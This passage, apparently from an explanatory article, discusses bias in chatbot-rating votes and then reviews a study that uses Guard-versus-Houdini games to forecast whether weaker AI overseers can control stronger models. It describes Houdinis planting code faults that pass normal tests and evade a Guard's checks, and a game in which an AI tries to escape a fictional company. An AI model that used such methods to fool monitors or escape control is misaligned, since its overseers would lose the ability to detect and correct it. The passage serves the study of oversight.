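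One explanation is that stronger models also organise their answers better, so the adjustment removes some of their real advantage. Another is that bold type attracts votes regardless of content. Both may be true, and we can't separate them by observing votes. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in conversations with one question and only 3.1% in longer ones, but users decide whether to continue a conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling the matter would take an experiment that varies presentation but not content. Until then, they recommend publishing both rankings.

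The case for adjustment is stronger when a feature clearly has nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to its model to correct for this. Debate experimenters can also prevent some problems, as Khan and colleagues did by limiting argument length.

### Can ratings forecast oversight?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to estimate how well a weaker AI system could oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to keep control, and a *Houdini*, which tries to escape it. Each model had separate ratings for the two roles, because a model can be good at detecting deception but bad at deceiving, or the reverse.

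They then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, for which they use its Chatbot Arena rating, *g*. Their formula has three parts. Below some level *g*₁, the model can't play the game properly, and its rating in the game stays at a minimum *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

rating in the game = *E*₁ + *α* × ( *g* − *g*₁ ).

Above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as it can, and the rating is flat again. The slope *α* is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. They first tested this on a simple counting game, where the ratings broadly followed the three-part pattern, and then on four games that imitate oversight. Where the data didn't show a flat part, they used a simpler line.

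| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two Houdinis argue | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
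| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to write a fault that passed the program's normal tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input, and went undetected in a majority vote of five checks by the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. In Wargames, both sides listed their actions each simulated month, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated what happened. After five months, Gemini decided whether the AI had escaped.

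Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is far higher than the success rates in the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The judge's improvement with general ability is more encouraging, although it was mostly absent on one of the four sets of questions.

The estimates allow for oversight in several stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage:

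P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

More stages make each contest less unequal but add chances to fail. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point in both roles, and the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard. The table compares a game that gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability with a game that favours neither.

| Stages | Success if the game favours the Guard by 400 points | Success if it favours neither |
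|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of stages for each game and use it in their estimates. They find that dividing the task helps when the game favours the Guard, and that a single stage is best when the game favours the Houdini.

### From 50 games to a forecast

In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 games. If a pair splits them evenly, the 95% interval is about 50% plus or minus 14 percentage points for the win rate, or zero plus or minus 96 points for the Elo difference. Debate used 20 questions from each dataset. With an even split of 20 independent debates, the margins would be 22 percentage points and 152 Elo points.

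Each Guard played 650 games against 13 Houdinis, including a copy of itself, so the ratings are more precise than the result of any one pairing. That many games gives a margin of about 27 points if the games are independent, the sides are evenly matched and the Bradley-Terry model fits. But the forecast also depends on the lines through these ratings. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart, and the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the lines continue unchanged beyond the models tested.

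A Guard rated 400 points below a Houdini wins 9% of the time. If that gap is off by 96 points, the Guard's real win rate could be as high as 15% (a gap of 304) or as low as 5% (a gap of 496). The estimates of 9.4%, 10.0% and 13.5% are therefore too close together to show which of the three games is safest.

Multiplying success rates across stages makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose a Guard wins 40 of 50 games, for an estimated success rate of 80%, and an overseer must succeed at several stages of the same difficulty. The interval for the overall success rate depends on whether the errors in the stage estimates are independent or all in the same direction.

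| Stages | Estimated overall success | Interval if errors are independent | Interval if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 69% to 91% | 69% to 91% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% to 63% | 33% to 76% |
| 5 | 33% | 23% to 43% | 16% to 63% |

The wider intervals are more relevant to forecasts like these because the same fitted lines are used to get the probability for every stage. If the line for Guards is too high, every stage can look too safe.

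The product also assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages may depend on each other, which could make the overall risk higher or lower. They also note that their Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to act as adversaries, which is very different from a model actually escaping.

They suggest that more realistic versions of these games could eventually estimate the chance of losing control of a powerful AI. If oversight has to succeed repeatedly, even a small chance of failure each time adds up. They define the *control half-life* as the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to half. If a Guard won all 50 of its games, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be 5.8% per round, and at that rate the half-life is only about 12 rounds.
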